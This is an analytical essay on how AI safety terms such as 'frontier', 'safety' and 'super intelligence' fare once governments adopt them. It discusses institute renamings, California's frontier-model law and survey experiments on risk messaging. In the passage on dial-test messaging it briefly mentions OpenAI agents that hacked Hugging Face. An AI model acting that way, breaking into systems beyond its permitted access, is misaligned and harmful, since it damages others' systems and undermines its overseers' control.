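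AI inspectors would lack a stable quantity to count. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount is as dangerous now as it was in 1970. An AI limit might instead cover any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained at that limit with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than half the EU's threshold. The limit would have to fall every year, and it would catch more and more harmless projects. A finished model is also a file, so a thief could copy it and inspectors would find nothing missing.

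Inspectors can miss things even when the material stays in one place. The agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments later agreed on wider inspection powers, but each state can choose whether to accept them.

Nuclear arms control has also weakened. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, listed the treaties that had recently collapsed and described global arms control as being at "a low ebb". This is a stronger argument against copying the bilateral treaties than against copying the inspectorate, which has outlasted several of them.

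The more serious obstacle is whom the agency would inspect. The NPT requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily. An AI agency built on the same terms would examine almost everyone except the United States and China, where the leading developers are. The IAEA was founded in 1957, 11 years before the NPT, so an inspectorate need not wait for a treaty. But both superpowers wanted the IAEA. In September 2026 the United States and China took opposite positions on AI governance at the Security Council, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The two had reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, but it is closer to the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on avoiding naval incidents at sea than to an inspectorate.

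## What do AI safety terms gain and lose when governments adopt them?

Governments can give a researcher's term support that the researcher cannot, such as a budget or a rival power's signature, but they can also change its meaning. Since 2023, the main terms of AI safety have gained official backing in several countries. But in 2025 Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and in September 2026 the White House gave "super intelligence" a new meaning by executive order.

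### What governments added

In November 2023, China and the United States both accepted the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about risks at the "frontier" of AI. The term probably helped, because it refers to a class of models and does not accuse any company or country. A declaration about Chinese surveillance or American market power would hardly have won both governments' support. The two governments gained a common subject, but it has not led them to a common policy, as their opposing positions at the Security Council in September 2026 showed.

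Britain committed £100 million to its taskforce before it adopted the terms "frontier" and "safety", so the terms did not create the budget. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of the same name that week. The terms did describe the work that British civil servants went on to do with the money.

Legal duties have followed within some countries, but not between them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, argued that carefully designed policies could reassure those most worried about the risks. That September the state enacted a law that defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers must report certain incidents to the state, including loss of control of such a model that causes death or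 injury. The largest developers must also publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. British officials used the terms "frontier" and "loss of control" to organise the Bletchley summit, and both are now part of binding law in the state where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have their headquarters.

Federal policy has moved more cautiously. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), a June 2026 order asks developers to let the government examine advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order's title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not include the word "safety".

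### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The previous government had launched it to study risks from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* quoted the announcement's statement that the institute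 would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

Three days before Kyle's speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain and the United States had then both refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain may have made the change to please Washington, but Kyle's stated reasons would also explain it. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), ministers gave another reason, that the growth they hoped to get from AI would be impossible unless they reduced its risks.

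The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* disputed the new word, "security", as well as the loss of "safety". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory and took it as a sign that the government now cared mainly about military uses of frontier AI. It argued that putting such models into defence systems would itself endanger national security, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses.

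The American change went further in tone. On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained, in a passage quoted by CIO Dive, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the center kept the job of finding vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems.

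Critics disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, argued in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, and saw this as a sign of support from both parties.

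The institutes' later work supports the second reading on dangerous capabilities and the first on almost everything else. The American centre published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that autumn. In July 2025 the British institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, five months after dropping the word "safety" from its name. But its remit no longer included bias, the kind of harm that already had the most victims.

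The change would be hard to express in Chinese because 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official reading the institute's old and new names in translation might not notice a difference.

### Who owns the word "safety"?

Long before the renaming, researchers argued about which harms the word "safety" should cover. One group studied harms that were already happening, such as biased decisions, surveillance and badly paid data work. Another worried about future systems that might kill people on a vast scale or escape control, and "AI safety" usually meant this second group's work.

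In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* responds with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle answers the objection that the danger is too speculative to discuss, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide its money between reducing a small chance of catastrophe and fixing a benefits office that is wrongly cutting people off today.

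*AI Safety* (2024) warns that officials might certify a harmful system as "safe". A racist predictive policing tool can pass every test of whether it helps terrorists or evades shutdown. The essay also suggests that technology bosses like the term "AI safety" because it does not threaten their position. Researchers concerned with poorer countries make similar criticisms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but objects to ranking them first, and points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's chatbots.

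*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step in the claim that company bosses benefit from talk of extinction. ChatGPT may have caused the rise in investment, and the fear may have followed that investment. Even if warnings did bring in money, it need not have come at the expense of work on present harms. But the paper concedes that executives who oppose regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well be drawing attention away from those harms.

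*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) rejects the idea of two camps as a caricature and criticizes the labels used for both. For example, people call bias a "near-term" problem, although it will be around for the foreseeable future, and the label can imply that anyone who cares about it is short-sighted. Not all AI researchers share the concern behind the warnings, either. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported little worry about it in a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. The survey by Grace and colleagues found more alarm, but it asked for probabilities, and a researcher can put a risk at 10 per cent without naming it as a main concern.

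### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this dispute in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later versions of the survey also asked how likely the outcomes were and how serious they would be.

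People who had read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third studies. Their concern about immediate harms did not reliably fall. In the first study, they also rated AI as more capable of causing those harms. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for testing many hypotheses. There was no such drop in the larger third study, where respondents in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

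The experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make readers forget about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, because participants saw five of them once and answered immediately. They provide no evidence about governments. A person can worry about two things at once, but an institute has to divide a fixed number of staff between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible. The British institute's agenda narrowed in this way, although ministers gave crime and national security as the reason, not extinction.

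People worried about catastrophe welcomed the result, but not everything about how it was presented. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the finding but objects to Hoes announcing it with the phrase "sci-fi doom".

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI people find most compelling. The study showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each of 15 sets. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while existential risk came last overall. Because the method ranks messages against each other, the lowest-ranked theme may still persuade some people. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can lower the whole theme's ranking, as apparently happened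 to mental health. The researchers work on campaigns and were looking for messages that mobilise people, but they measured what people said would move them, not whether anyone later signed a petition.

Single words may matter less than either side assumes. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave people in the United States one of two versions of several pages of explanatory articles about AI. Depending on the version, the articles stated that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do" or "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers collected 815 responses between January and May 2026, not counting people who failed a reading test. The humanlike wording made little or no difference to opinions about losing control of AI, job losses or safety testing. A separate group of 97 people, who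 read articles about the dangers of AI, changed their views substantially. As in the Zurich experiments, participants read the material in one sitting, and the researchers do not rule out a slow effect from years of such language.

Campaigners may not have to choose between current and future harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women who registered their reactions as they listened to messages. The story that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, and finally to future catastrophes. These were focus groups, so the result still needs to be tested in a larger study.

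### Who benefits from "frontier"?

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) compares "frontier" with similar terms. "General-purpose AI" stresses the breadth of what a model can do, "foundation model" its role as a base for other products, and "frontier" its position relative to other models. The article also notes that "frontier" has critics. One of them, the ethicist Gina Helfrich, argued in 2024 that people should reject the term because it feeds hype and steers discussion towards existential risk.

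Governments have practical reasons to start with the largest models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that society is likely to be least prepared for what the newest systems can do. Few firms build these systems, so a government can keep track of them without hiring thousands of inspectors.

Many harmful systems are nowhere near the frontier, so laws written around "frontier models" miss them. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a risk-scoring model that took nationality into account. Training such a model takes a tiny fraction of California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a frontier-model law would not have covered it.

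The term "frontier AI" benefits smaller developers, as well as agencies and employers that use simple scoring software, because the heaviest duties fall on others. The leading companies take on those duties, but they also get a label that advertises their products as the best in the world and a regular place in the talks. They may also gain some legal protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes protecting developers that volunteer for certification by private bodies from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

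### Superintelligence as a prize

The abilities that led the Future of Life Institute to call for a ban on superintelligence also give countries a reason to race for it. A country that owned a machine better at planning than any general and better at design than any engineer might expect to dominate the rest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this hope could start a race in which governments and companies neglect safety. They think that China does not yet appear bent on racing and that the United States should avoid provoking it. The hope also depends on the winner being able to control the machine, an assumption that supporters of a ban reject.

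The White House's AI plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance" without relying on the word "superintelligence". President Trump adopted the word at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said that "artificial" made the technology sound fake and that American documents would use "super intelligence" instead (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. That same week, the leaders of Norway and Finland were collecting signatures for their call to control frontier models.

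Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out that "super intelligence" already referred to hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities. Trump signed the order renaming AI a week later. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "SI" now covers whatever American law already defines as AI, and that agencies must use it in letters, reports and policy documents. The only consultation the order cites is a social media poll in which 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super" over "superior". The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a proper definition for Congress.

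Six technology executives signed an accompanying document, which Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, describes as a separate accord. One was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in 2023 had signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

The lawyer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. In October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the term "artificial intelligence" to be "the enemy". But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'* that the order binds only federal agencies and that the courts limit how far he can press companies and journalists.

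### Does the term still rule anything out?

Terms ordinarily lose some of their meaning when governments reach agreement. Delegates at the Geneva talks knew what they were giving up when they dropped "meaningful". Distortion is different because officials keep a term's authority while giving it a meaning that its first users would not recognise. The two governments that renamed their institutes did not distort a term in this sense, since they openly discarded a word they no longer wanted.

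One way to judge a term after a government adopts it is to ask whether it still rules anything out. A useful term should exclude some systems or forbid someone to do something.

"Frontier AI" is a meaningful term in California law, where its definition excludes almost every AI system in use and a developer may not hide a reportable incident. It means much less in the commitments that companies made at Delhi, which a company could keep while releasing a model that anyone would consider dangerous.

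When the British institute opened, "AI safety" already covered problems ranging from biased software to the loss of human control. "Security" is narrower, so the new name gives a better idea of what the staff will work on. Under either name, the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model, since it relies on developers to cooperate with its tests.

"Super intelligence", as the American government now uses it, no longer distinguishes advanced systems from ordinary ones. It covers everything that meets the statutory definition of AI, which includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so a spam filter qualifies. Campaigners had used the word only for systems that did not yet exist, so people could understand and argue about their demand for a ban on building superintelligence. In the federal sense, the same ban would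 outlaw spam filters. The White House may yet partly reverse this change. The News International's *Trump draws a crucial line between 'artificial intelligence' and 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported in October that the White House was considering how to distinguish the two terms and how to regulate the developers of advanced AI. A definition limited to the most capable systems would again exclude ordinary software, and Congress could attach duties to it.
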